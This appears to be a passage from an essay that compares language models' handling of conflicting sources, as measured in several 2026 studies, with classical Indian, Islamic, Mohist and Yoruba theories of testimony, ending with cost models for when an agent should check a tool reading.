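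This overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers numbered the answers instead of lettering them, rephrased the instruction, or removed every mention of sources from it. In each version, between 9 and 11 of the 13 models put both institutions first.

Repetition strongly affected which source the models preferred. When two social media users each posted the same table, every model preferred their answer to the government's, an average shift of about 34 percentage points. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was still about 30 points. But when the researchers named two users above a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer, and the shift was only about 6 points.

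The models were therefore responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. A search that returns several copies of an outdated page about Saturn's moons might mislead a model in the same way. Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but it did not restore the original ranking for most of them. Further training worked better for the one small model tested. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved most of the model's original preferences.

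The models' preference for governments may partly reflect the knowledge condition. The researchers matched each government body to its subject, and a civil registry is well placed to know a birth date. The newspapers and private people had no such connection to the subject. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models defer to governments in general or recognize that a particular office keeps the relevant records. No source had a motive to mislead, so the results also do not show how the models weigh honesty.

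The forced choice was less of a problem than it might seem. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose a date in most cases, although nothing in the tables showed which date was correct.

In a smaller test relevant to deference to users, the researchers labelled one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to favour the "AI Assistant" table, while larger ones tended to favour the "User" table. The Gemma models favoured the "User" table at every size.

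### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgment

A model that ranks newspapers above social media may still fail to tell a good newspaper from a bad one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which uses 132 real news outlets, each with a reliability score that combines ratings from several organisations.

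A model first answered a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it that one of the outlets had given a particular answer, and asked again. That answer was either the true number or the true number multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. Thirteen models went through nearly 670,000 such trials.

The models' answers hardly moved further for more reliable outlets, which suggests that the models took little account of reliability. The size of the move had a correlation of about 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When two outlets made the same claim about the same question, the answers moved further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, with ties counted as half.

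A model might do this because it misjudges the outlets' reliability, or because it judges reliability correctly but doesn't use that judgment in its answers. To separate these faults, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet before answering again, and told them to change their answers more for outlets they considered reliable. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they were often wrong but better than guessing. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The researchers conclude that both faults contribute.

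Models probably act on their own ratings of outlets more than the figure of 0.46 suggests. How far an answer moves also depends on the distance between the outlet's number and the model's first answer, which varies greatly between questions. So even a model that weighted every outlet exactly by its own rating would score well below 1.

The reliability scores roughly measure whether an outlet knows what it reports and reports it honestly, although they do not separate the two. The models can partly judge an outlet's reliability, but this barely affects their answers unless they are prompted to use it. This fits the results from *Whose Facts Win?* fairly well. Models distinguish between kinds of source, such as a government office and a stranger online, but much less between reliable and unreliable sources of the same kind.

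Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but no better at distinguishing outlets. GPT-5 kept a correct answer against a false claim 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current models would therefore probably do better than the 31% to 41% that Li and colleagues found, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The less accurate a model was on a set of questions, the less often changing its answer in response to an outside claim brought it closer to the truth.

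Learn2Discern attributed false numbers to reliable outlets as often as to unreliable ones, so considering the outlet could not have made a model's answers more accurate. The scores also apply to each outlet as a whole. A newspaper that covers politics carefully is not necessarily an authority on the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, another of the questions, so a model could reasonably give it little extra credit on that subject.

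### How far a good record extends

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave speakers a track record on one subject and had language models judge their claims about another. In a fictional village called Harrow, Oren and Teo forecast the river level every week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, no better than chance. Six models saw the full record and then rated explanations of other village events from 0 to 100. For example, one explanation attributed a summer fever to the goat pens on the east bank, and another attributed it to the spirits of the burial ground.

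The table shows how many more points an explanation received when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. For the last two columns, the prompt cast the model as a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as resident | Spiritual causes, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
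| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models applied the record to natural explanations but hardly at all to spiritual ones. They may have found spirits too improbable for anyone's endorsement to matter, since spiritual explanations that nobody endorsed scored between 0 and 7. In the version set in a village where spirits exist, those scores rose to between 26 and 63. The gap in how far the models applied the record then closed for Qwen3.5 but remained for the two Claude models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. This version also changed the model's role, so the models may have been playing a part.

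Here the models did give more weight to speakers who had shown knowledge, and they limited that weight by subject, which resembles the idea of a speaker who is trustworthy in a particular matter. But the limits were not very precise. Someone who predicts river levels well may not know why a fever spreads, yet five models gave 18 to 30 points more weight to the better forecaster's word on such causes. Guan never reveals the true causes, so the experiment cannot show which of these judgments were right.

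The forecaster's explanation of the record also mattered. When the better forecaster attributed it to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points. The advantage on spiritual causes did not grow by more than about one point in any model. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only as a resident of the village with spirits, gave a forecaster guided by a spirit substantially more credit about spirits. Because the forecasts were identical in every version, the models were reacting to the process that supposedly produced them. Indian epistemologists would also ask about that process.

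In a separate experiment, Guan replaced the record with a job title. The models rated obscure New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the scientist more credible, but the models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format. After Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favoured the scientist in 10 of 12. All the statements were meaningless, so neither speaker could have known them to be true, and the models were matching the speaker's job title to the vocabulary of the statement.

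### Impossible statistics and conflicts of interest

Dharmakīrti warned that people can fake the signs of a trustworthy speaker. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice when the signs of knowledge are false. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, gave an estimate alone, with a sensible description of a method, or with that description and some statistics.

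Some of the statistics were impossible. In one version, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and put customer retention at 75%, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. A sample of that size gives a margin of about 1.7 points.

When the models had to review this claim on its own for statistical problems, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. When they had to estimate retention themselves in the chat, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the margin in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. Across the three subjects the researchers tested, adding impossible statistics to the method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

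Some trust in the analyst is reasonable, because a careful method is evidence of knowledge and a mistake in the margin of error does not make the estimate of 75% wrong. But adding impossible statistics should have made the analyst less credible than describing the method alone, and instead it made the analyst more credible. The models were responding to the appearance of knowledge, though not to every kind of technical language, since an analyst who described a method unsuited to the task gained almost no credibility.

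The researchers also tried a checklist of the kinds of statistical fault to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence when the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
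| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With the checklist, the gap between models' trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones widened in all six models. This supports a more favourable reading than Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, although three models also trusted valid statistics less and two trusted impossible ones more. The checklist is also unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because its writer must know in advance what kind of fault to expect.

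The contrast between reviewing a claim and using it has two weaknesses. The chat added other sources, but it also changed the request from a review to an estimate, so the other sources may not be what distracted the models. The models also did not always spot the fault when they reviewed the claim on its own. In a marketing example, where seeing the problem takes specialist knowledge, they identified it in at most 23% of reviews. The study also had no true answer to compare the estimates with, so it cannot show how much the impossible statistics reduced their accuracy.

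The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models. Classifiers trained on one subject could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another when the claim stood alone, but did little better than chance when it was part of the chat. In Yang and colleagues' study, false program outputs left a clear internal trace that the models often failed to use. The models given statistics may not have checked them at all, although the classifiers could have missed a more complicated trace.

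This is the only one of the five studies that varied the speakers' motives. In some versions of the chat, a message included what the researchers call a conflict-of-interest disclosure. These disclosures changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on the same scale, and making the team's leader sound more senior did not change it. Adding a method and valid statistics to a bare claim changed it by 0.445 when the analyst stood alone.

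Ignoring seniority is consistent with Vātsyāyana's view, which did not make rank a condition of trustworthiness. The result for conflicts of interest is harder to interpret, because several of the disclosures reveal no real conflict. An advertising agency that uses its own figures to argue for doubling its fee has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But one of the disease analyst's disclosures was that the same forecasting model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance detected it, which is a reason to trust the analyst more. The small average effect therefore does not show that models would ignore a motive as plain as the agency's.

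## Reports and first-hand knowledge in Islamic, Chinese and Yoruba thought

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, every model preferred a table posted by two social media users over a different table from a government. The models could not tell whether one user had copied the other. Muslim scholars who studied reports about the Prophet Muhammad had a method for such questions, because each report came with the names of the people who had passed it on. The Mohists of ancient China and a group of Yoruba healers in modern Nigeria also classified knowledge by how a person received it. The Mohists ranked hearsay equal to observation, while the healers ranked it well below.

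A medical example can be used to compare the three traditions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ginger relieves migraine, and the chatbot finds the claim that it does on the websites of a health magazine, a pharmacy and a shop that sells ginger capsules. The magazine based its article on a clinical trial in which patients took ginger with an ordinary painkiller, but it didn't mention the painkiller. The pharmacy's blog and the shop copied the magazine, and none of this can be learned from the three pages.

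### Chains of named transmitters

A hadith is a report of something Muhammad said or did. It consists of a text and a chain (isnād), which names who heard the report from whom, back to someone who witnessed the event. As the chains grew longer after Muhammad's death in 632, people introduced lies and honest mistakes.

Ibn al-Ṣalāḥ, a thirteenth-century scholar, defined a sound hadith partly by its chain of narrators. *Lesson 11- Continuation of the conditions of Sahih* (2023) explains that the chain must have no missing link, which requires proof that each narrator heard the report from the one before. IslamQA adds that the narrators must have good character and a reputation for good memory and precision.

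Critics checked the links by comparing dates and places. A man born after his supposed teacher's death could not have heard anything from him. Muslim ibn al-Ḥajjāj, who compiled one of the most respected collections in the ninth century, generally accepted a link if the two narrators had lived at the same time and could have met. Stricter critics wanted evidence that they had met.

Nyāya does not require the hearer to check the speaker, but hadith critics wanted evidence of these qualities for every person in the chain. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes the biographical records they kept for this purpose. A chain was only as reliable as its weakest narrator, and the same man could be reliable about one teacher's reports and weak about another's. Critics often applied a stricter standard to narrators who paraphrased a report, because the paraphrase depended on how well they had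 understood it. The text of a report was still open to criticism even if its chain was perfect.

In the ginger example, the three pages count as one chain because two of them copied the third. Hadith scholars used the term pivot (madār) for a narrator in whom several chains meet, and they gave less weight to agreement among such chains. The error came one link earlier, when the magazine's writer paraphrased the trial and left out the painkiller. If the magazine doesn't name the trial, the chain is broken and the claim counts as weak, however respectable the magazine is.

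### Why many chains give certainty

Most people are certain that Mecca exists, including those who have never been there and could not say who told them. Weiss (2018), in *Knowledge of the Past*, sets out how al-Ghazālī, a theologian and jurist who died in 1111, explained this. A report gives certainty by mass transmission (tawātur) if it meets four conditions:

1. The people who make the report know it to be true and are not giving an opinion.
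2. They know it through their senses.
3. There are too many of them to have made it up together.
4. The first three conditions hold at every stage, from the witnesses to the latest hearers.

When a report comes through a single chain of narrators, one liar or one bad memory can spoil it, and the hearer can never quite rule that out. Weiss notes that most reports, even in the canonical collections, therefore count only as probable. A very large group cannot coordinate a lie, so its members' characters matter much less. According to ShiaVault's *Hadith al-Thaqalayn*, al-Ghazālī held that mass transmission gives knowledge even when the narrators are sinners.

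Other theorists set the required number of speakers at forty or seventy, but al-Ghazālī thought that only God knows it. On his account, people find that they are certain a report is true, and can infer from this that they have heard it from enough people, rather than counting the speakers to decide whether it is true.

Al-Ghazālī also knew that large numbers of people repeat falsehoods. A few people can invent a story together and pass it to many others, who spread it in good faith. His example was the claim that Muhammad appointed ʿAlī as the first imam, which Shiʿi Muslims accept and Sunnis like him reject. The claim had too many supporters for all of them to have conspired, but he held that it did not come from real witnesses.

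Weiss objects that this leaves no way to settle such a dispute. Each side is certain, false reports can circulate as widely as true ones, and the two sides disagree about whether the first speakers saw what they described. Al-Ghazālī did distinguish certainty from firm belief. Akay (2025), in *Kesinlik Açısından Meşhur Haberlerin Değeri*, explains that a firm belief would waver if a prophet or a highly trusted scholar reported the opposite, whereas certainty would not. But this test measures only how firmly someone holds a belief, so a stubborn person could pass it while being wrong. The theory is better at explaining why people know that Mecca exists than at settling contested cases.

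Under its fourth condition, a thousand websites copying the magazine's claim would not make it mass-transmitted, because at one stage there was only one writer. The second condition is also a problem, because nobody perceives that ginger relieves migraine in general. A patient only feels one headache fade. Al-Ghazālī classed knowledge of such general effects as induction from repeated experience, and one of his examples was that scammony, a plant used as a purgative, "relieves the bowels." A chatbot that has read the three websites has only a report of somebody else's induction.

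The division between mass-transmitted and other reports began in theology and legal theory. *Notes on the Term Mutawātir and Its Reception in Hadīth Criticism* (2009) argues that, from the fifteenth century onwards, some hadith experts caused confusion by trying to apply this division to their own material. Scholars also recognised "famous" reports, which have sound chains of narrators but fall short of mass transmission. Akay finds that the standing of these reports is still disputed.

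### Forged chains

Anyone who invents a saying can also invent a chain of respected transmitters, which makes the lie more convincing. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later jurists had extended many chains backwards, attributing their own doctrines to earlier and earlier authorities. G. H. A. Juynboll suspected that where many chains converge on one man, he may have put the report into circulation.

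The historian Harald Motzki responded by comparing the chains of transmission with the wording of the texts. If the versions that supposedly came through one student share odd wordings, and those from another student share different ones, the chains probably reflect real transmission. Faking a consistent pattern of small variations across dozens of versions is much harder than copying a list of names. The method needs many surviving versions, so it is little help with a report that has a single chain.

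### The Mohists on hearsay, explanation and observation

The Mohists followed the philosopher Mozi during China's Warring States period (479–221 BC). Later members of the school wrote the Canons, a collection of very short statements with explanations, probably between the late fourth and the mid third century BC. One canon lists three ways of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* describes them as hearsay (wén), which is receiving what somebody passes along; explanation (shuō), which is reasoning; and knowing in person (qīn), which is observing something oneself.

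The Mohists give the example of an object hidden in a room. Somebody tells a man outside that the hidden object is the same colour as the white object in front of him, and he concludes that it is white. The Mohists call this knowledge by explanation, but it also depends on what he sees and what he has heard.

Unlike Nyāya, which ranks perception first, the Mohists did not rank these three. They explained reporting as making someone know, so a person can know a thing simply from hearing it. They placed the grounds for doubt in the circumstances and not in the unreliability of the senses or of speakers, and they named four:

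- The conditions are unusual, as when someone mistakes a man for an ox in fog.
- The evidence is too slight. Lifting a load of feathers does not show that a man is strong.
- Several causes could explain the result. A fighter who collapses may have been drinking, or the midday heat may have overcome him.
- The thing may have changed since the person learned of it.

The third ground applies to the ginger trial, because if every patient also took a painkiller, either the ginger or the painkiller could have stopped the headaches. A comparison group that took only the painkiller would remove this doubt. The fourth ground is the problem with old counts of Saturn's moons.

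The Canons also distinguish knowing names from knowing how to match names to things. A blind man may correctly say that bright things are white but be unable to pick out a white object. Similarly, a language model trained only on text can write accurate sentences about ginger but has never had to pick out a piece of it.

Earlier Mohists had a different method, which they used to attack fatalism. In the Chinese Text Project's *Anti-Fatalism I*, Mozi compares arguing without a standard to marking the directions of sunrise and sunset on a turning potter's wheel. He proposes three tests of a doctrine: whether it agrees with the deeds of the ancient sage-kings, whether it agrees with what ordinary people have seen and heard, and whether it benefits the country when the government acts on it. The essay survives in three versions, and *Mwo dz 35-37 "Against Fate"* points out that one of them replaces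 the eyes and ears of the people with the books of ancient kings, which turns the test of observation into a second test of precedent.

The second test is weak even in its original form, because it relies on what many people say they have seen, regardless of where their stories came from. Mozi used it to argue that ghosts exist. Ginger could pass the first two tests because it has long been used and has many satisfied customers. The third is harder to pass, because if ginger does little by itself, patients who give up their painkillers for it will get worse, which would reveal the magazine's omission.

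### What Yoruba healers count as knowing

Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo studied how people use the Yoruba words *mọ̀* and *gbàgbọ́*, which dictionaries translate as "know" and "believe". In *Knowledge, Belief, and Witchcraft* (1986), they relied on about twelve masters of medicine in the Ekiti region of Nigeria. They concluded that *mọ̀* applies only to what people have witnessed and understood for themselves. *Gbàgbọ́*, which combines words for accepting and hearing, covers whatever people accept from others. In *Yoruba epistemology*, Hallen (2018) counts what people accept from books, the media and oral tradition as *gbàgbọ́*.

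By this standard, Americans today do not know that George Washington was their first president. They accept it as something that may be true. Al-Ghazālī would have counted it as certain, like the existence of Mecca.

Hallen illustrates the distinction with two people who disagree about what car a friend drives. They can settle it by visiting her and looking. If she lives too far away, they can phone her, but what she tells them is still second-hand, even though she is the best person to ask. Hallen arranges information in three levels. The first is what people have witnessed, which is certain. The second is second-hand information that somebody could still check, and the third is information that nobody can check and people can only discuss.

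Because so much depends on other people's word, speakers have duties, which may include explaining exactly how they got a piece of information, whether they saw it themselves, and how sure they are. Hearers judge speakers' character from behavior they have seen themselves, including how carefully the speakers meet these duties.

Kalumba (2008), in *Four Problems with Barry Hallen's Analytic Experiments in African Philosophy*, points out that the healers do not keep to the definition of *mọ̀*. They say that a person can *mọ̀* by introspection whether he is somebody's enemy, and that others *mọ̀* his character by inferring it from his behaviour. Some people with special insight can supposedly *mọ̀* what is happening across town. Kalumba adds that Hallen never published the questions he put to the healers, so readers cannot tell how much the questions shaped the answers.

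These are serious objections to a sharp distinction between seeing and everything else, although Kalumba does not speak Yoruba and leaves questions of language to others. Janvid (2021), in *Testimony in African epistemology revisited*, uses Hallen and Sodipo's own cases to argue that their view of testimony is too restrictive. Irikefe, in *The Prospects of the Method of Wide Reflective Equilibrium*, questions the general approach and argues that a theory of knowledge should balance a culture's concepts against philosophical considerations. A dozen specialists are also a narrow basis for describing how millions of Yoruba speakers think.

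Kalumba quotes Hallen's own example of a headache remedy. A man learns a recipe from his grandfather, and it remains second-hand information until he has prepared it, given it to someone and watched it work. A user who reads about ginger, takes some and feels her migraine fade would likewise move from *gbàgbọ́* to *mọ̀*. But migraines also end without treatment, and a trial with a proper comparison group would be better evidence than her one experience. Ranking first-hand experience above all reports is therefore a poor rule for medicine. The duty to explain where a claim came from is more useful, and a chatbot could meet it by telling the user that it read the claim on three websites and has not looked at the trial.

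### How a language model breaks the chain

A chatbot that answers from its weights gives the text of a report without its chain of transmission. Muzaffar Iqbal, a scholar of the Qur'an, objects to this on religious grounds in *Can ChatGPT Be Islamic?* (2025). He argues that Islamic knowledge has always passed between people who trust one another and answer to God for what they teach, and that a fluent machine may obscure where authority lies. He still uses ChatGPT, which took less than a minute to make him a table of the thirty-three senses of "guidance" that earlier scholars had found in the Qur'an, although some of the verses it chose were wrong. His objection would apply even if every verse had been right, because getting the table right would not make anyone answerable for it.

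The argument is strongest for parametric knowledge, which has no identifiable speaker. A model can even invent references, the equivalent of forging a chain. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites a check which found that 44.5% of the references did not exist in research proposals a leading model had drafted without consulting the literature. Kubsch adds that fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is, much as a list of respected names does.

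Searching the web and citing real pages restores part of the chain, because a reader can open the magazine's article and check whether it supports the chatbot's answer. But three citations for the ginger claim look like three independent witnesses, because they don't show that two of the sites copied the third. Raja also points out that in a knowledge base maintained by AI, the chain behind a claim has at least four links: the original source, a program that extracts the text, a model that rewrites it and a model that composes the answer. A citation to a page does not show at which link the claim changed.

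Provenance records, which log each step as a system carries it out, can show this. If the magazine had mentioned the painkiller and the rewriting model had dropped it, an engineer could find the error by comparing the text before and after the rewrite. But the record begins only when the system fetches the page, so it does not cover what the magazine's writer did with the trial, and it cannot recover sources for claims that come from the model's weights. Engineers need to keep the record from the start because they may be unable to reconstruct the steps later.

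### An AI system modelled on hadith criticism

Few people have tried to build these older methods into AI. Raja knows of no earlier system that adapts hadith criticism in this way. Most work that connects the two fields uses AI to study hadith, for instance by identifying narrators or grading reports.

Raja's system stores a chain for every claim and treats each website, program and model version as a narrator. It grades narrators separately for each subject, and a new version of a model starts without a grade. The system then combines the grade of the chain with a separate check of the claim against what the knowledge base already contains:

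| Chain | Claim fits | Claim conflicts | System cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all narrators reliable | Use it | Send to a human | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, some narrators ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Broken, or with a weak narrator | Hold and look for another chain | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| With a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

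To test the system, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, assigned them to simulated narrators and corrupted some, for example by swapping digits or reversing signs. Of the 14,001 claims set aside for evaluation, the system quarantined 4,057, all of which had passed through a rejected narrator. This result mostly confirms that the program follows its own rule. Because the system judges a chain by its least reliable narrator, it discards true reports along with false ones. The narrator it learned to reject was designed to have an error rate of 15%, so most of the quarantined claims were probably sound.

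Audits gave three of the four narrators the right grade. The fourth had the highest error rate, 18%, but never received a grade because, according to Raja, too few of its claims appeared in the data used for grading. A new or rarely used website could go ungraded for the same reason.

The system released no corrupted claims, but it released at most 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison. An ungated system would be far more useful and far less accurate, and Raja acknowledges that the test cannot show which approach is better at the same level of output. The main obstacle was the content check, which was inconclusive for most ordinary sentences.

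The system can raise a claim's grade when a second, independent chain supports it. In a test on two physics textbooks with different authors and publishers, it did so for all 104 matching pairs of statements. It judges independence by whether the chains share a narrator, a family of models or an original source. Raja concedes that two sources that repeat the same inherited mistake can pass this check. The pharmacy's page could therefore count as independent support for the magazine's claim about ginger, unless someone had recorded that the pharmacy copied it.

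## When a source needs checking

Raja's system trusts a website or program according to its record, which comes from audits. Somebody could then ask how reliable the audits are. Nāgārjuna, the second-century Buddhist, raised the same question about the whole theory of sources of knowledge.

### Nāgārjuna's regress

If every belief needs support from a source of knowledge, then so does the belief that perception is such a source. If that support comes from a second source, the second needs a third, and so on without end. If the belief about perception needs no support, Nyāya philosophers must explain why an ordinary belief about a desk does.

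Nāgārjuna accepted some endless series, such as chains of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him explains that this series of justifications is harmful because the whole burden of proof shifts at each stage to the one before.

Nāgārjuna rejected the idea that a source can establish its own reliability. The article compares this to choosing the best tin openers from a set of strange gadgets without trying them on a tin. Another idea is that sources and objects establish each other. If a man sees an apple on the table, then picks it up and eats it, he has evidence that his sight works. But whatever deceived him about the apple might also deceive him about eating it. Agreement among sources is not enough either, since a fairy tale can be coherent. Nāgārjuna concluded that nothing is a source of knowledge by its own nature. People adjust their views about sources and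 about things until the two fit.

The *Nyāya-sūtra* replies that a lamp makes other things visible and is itself visible. Vātsyāyana explains a better example, in which a merchant weighs gold on scales, and if he doubts them, he can test them with a piece of gold whose weight he already knows. This shows that we can check a source by ordinary means, but it does not yet stop the regress, because somebody had to weigh that piece of gold on other scales.

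### Kumārila's answer

Kumārila, the seventh-century Mīmāṃsā philosopher, held that validity is intrinsic (*svataḥ prāmāṇya*), meaning that a cognition counts as valid as soon as it arises. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a cognition counts as valid only after another cognition has confirmed it.
2. The confirming cognition then needs confirming too, and so on without end.
3. If the confirming cognition can stand by itself, there is no reason to deny this to the original one.
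4. Therefore every cognition counts as valid when it arises, and only a later cognition can overturn it.

His commentators added that if people had to wait for confirmation, "the whole world would be blind."

Two things can overturn a cognition, and Keating calls them defeaters in *Kumārila Bhaṭṭa and Pārthasārathi Miśra on First- and Higher-Order Knowing*. One is a contrary cognition, as when a man who thought he saw silver looks again and sees a shell. The other is the discovery of a fault in what caused the cognition, as when a man sees a yellow shell and then learns that he has an eye disease. Pārthasārathi, an eleventh-century commentator, thought this second kind of defeat took longer, because the man still has to work out that the yellow comes from the disease.

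Kumārila thought people should not suspect a fault unless there is a defeater. McCrea (2018), in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*, translates an earlier commentator, Umbeka, who adds that a rational person does not doubt a clear cognition merely because others have turned out to be wrong. When cognitions conflict repeatedly, so that something looks like silver, then doesn't, then does again, Kumārila expected three or four cognitions to settle the matter.

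Pārthasārathi describes opponents, evidently followers of Dharmakīrti, who wanted beliefs tested through action. In their view, seeing a jar does not establish that there is one, but carrying water in it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, Kumārila answers that the experience of carrying water is just another cognition. Failing to carry water could overturn the belief in the jar, but succeeding gives no fundamentally different kind of support than seeing the jar does.

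The regress argument proves that if people know anything, they must accept some cognitions without checking them first, but not that they should accept all of them. Step 3 is the weak point, because there may be good reason to trust the confirming cognition more than the one it confirms. Carrying water involves touch and weight as well as sight, so fewer illusions could account for it. *Means of Valid Cognition Other than Verbal Testimony* also objects, in its discussion of Kumārila, that a cognition could be valid or invalid from the start without anyone yet knowing which.

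The argument also does not prove that an accepted cognition is true. Pārthasārathi stressed that the "silver" was a shell all along, so the man's belief was false even though he was entitled to it. The commentators disagreed about whether "validity" means truth or justification, but McCrea shows that Umbeka and Pārthasārathi both allowed people to accept a cognition without testing it.

The same limit applies to the Vedas. Kumārila's principle permits someone to believe that a sacrifice leads to heaven, since nobody can observe that it doesn't. But a claim may remain undefeated only because nobody can test it, and that isn't evidence that it is true.

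### The Nyāya answer

Nyāya holds that validity is extrinsic (*parataḥ prāmāṇya*). A person can know something without knowing that he knows it, and he needs a further cognition to establish that he knows it. This seems to invite Nāgārjuna's regress. Vātsyāyana replied that if there were such a regress, "everyday action and discourse would not go on", and yet they do. When people need to vouch for a belief, they identify its source, with a thought such as "My knowledge is perceptual", and continue what they were doing.

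He argues that checking a belief requires using a source, but not checking that source too. A merchant who tests his scales with a known weight does not have to test the weight unless he has reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule "Innocent until reasonably challenged". It adds that Nyāya also certifies beliefs by whether the actions they guide succeed.

Identifying the source of a belief doesn't always reveal a mistake, because a man who mistakes a rope for a snake would also say that his knowledge is perceptual. Success in action is often a better test, although it confirms only what the action depended on. If a cook believes a bin holds 40 kg of flour and bakes all day without running out, she has learned that there was enough, but the bin may have held only 35 kg.

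In practice, the two schools differ less than their slogans suggest. Both accept beliefs by default, and Keating argues that Kumārila, as Pārthasārathi interprets him, also required an independent check before someone could know that he knows. They still disagree about what a successful check does. In Keating's account of Kumārila, later cognitions that agree with the original do not make it more valid. For Nyāya, a successful check can establish that the belief is true, which the person did not know before.

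### Grounds for doubt

The *Nyāya-sūtra* defines doubt as wavering between alternatives when nothing specific settles which is right. Vātsyāyana found five grounds for doubt in this definition. The right-hand column applies them to an agent that orders supplies for a bakery. The flour bin stands on a scale, which returns "40 kg" when the agent queries it.

| Ground for doubt | Classical example | Example for the bakery's agent |
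|---|---|---|
| Shared features | A tall shape could be a man or a post | "Flour" could mean bread flour or cake flour |
| A feature found nowhere else | Sound has a unique property, so it is unclear whether it is a substance, a quality or an action | The return includes a code that no other scale uses, so the agent can't tell what kind of reading it is |
| Conflicting testimony | One school teaches that there is a self, another that there is none | The stock log implies that only 15 kg are left |
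| Uncertain perception | People see water in a tank, but also in a mirage | A working scale could return 40 kg, but so could a stuck one |
| Uncertain non-perception | People fail to see water that isn't there, but also water inside the roots of a tree | The log shows no flour taken today, but perhaps nobody wrote it down |

Uddyotakara counted only the first three as separate grounds for doubt and treated the other two as conditions that every doubt must meet. His version is safer for an agent. If knowing that scales sometimes stick were enough for doubt, the agent would have to check every reading, then check whatever it used for checking, and Nāgārjuna's regress would return. Vātsyāyana partly avoided this by allowing doubt only when no available evidence settles the matter.

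### Two procedures for a tool return

Kumārila's answer suggests a procedure that can be called *accept until defeated*:

1. Accept the 40 kg and act on it.
2. Record which later conclusions depend on it.
3. If something contradicts the reading or reveals a fault in the scale, withdraw the reading and reconsider those conclusions.

The Nyāya answer suggests *check on doubt*:

1. Accept the 40 kg provisionally.
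2. Before acting, look for any of the listed grounds for doubt.
3. If there are none, act. If there is one, consult a source that the doubt does not affect, for instance by asking the baker to look in the bin.
4. Afterwards, treat the success or failure of the action as a further test.

The Nyāya philosophers explained how doubts arise but did not tell people to look for them. An agent probably needs that instruction, because otherwise it may never open the stock log.

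An agent that accepts a reading until it is defeated orders no flour on Monday. On Thursday the baker writes that the bin is empty, and the agent withdraws the reading too late. If an engineer then reports that the scale has been stuck since Sunday, the agent must also reconsider all other readings since then. An agent that checks a reading when in doubt opens the log on Monday, finds 15 kg, asks the baker and orders flour in time.

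Suppose that looking in the bin also costs £2 of the baker's time and always gives the right answer. Out of 1,000 readings, 100 have a ground for doubt, and 20 of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 9 are wrong. Suppose also that reading the log costs nothing, and that contrary evidence reaches the agent too late unless it looks. The table shows the total cost of three policies.

| Cost of acting on a wrong reading | Accept until defeated | Check on doubt | Check everything |
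|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £145 | £245 | £2,000 |
| £100 | £2,900 | £1,100 | £2,000 |
| £1,000 | £29,000 | £9,200 | £2,000 |

A perfect check is worth making if pL > c, where p is the probability that the reading is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c is the cost of the check. Here c is £2, and p is 20% for a doubtful reading and 1% for any other. Checking doubtful readings is worthwhile if an error costs more than £10, and checking every reading is worthwhile if an error costs more than £200.

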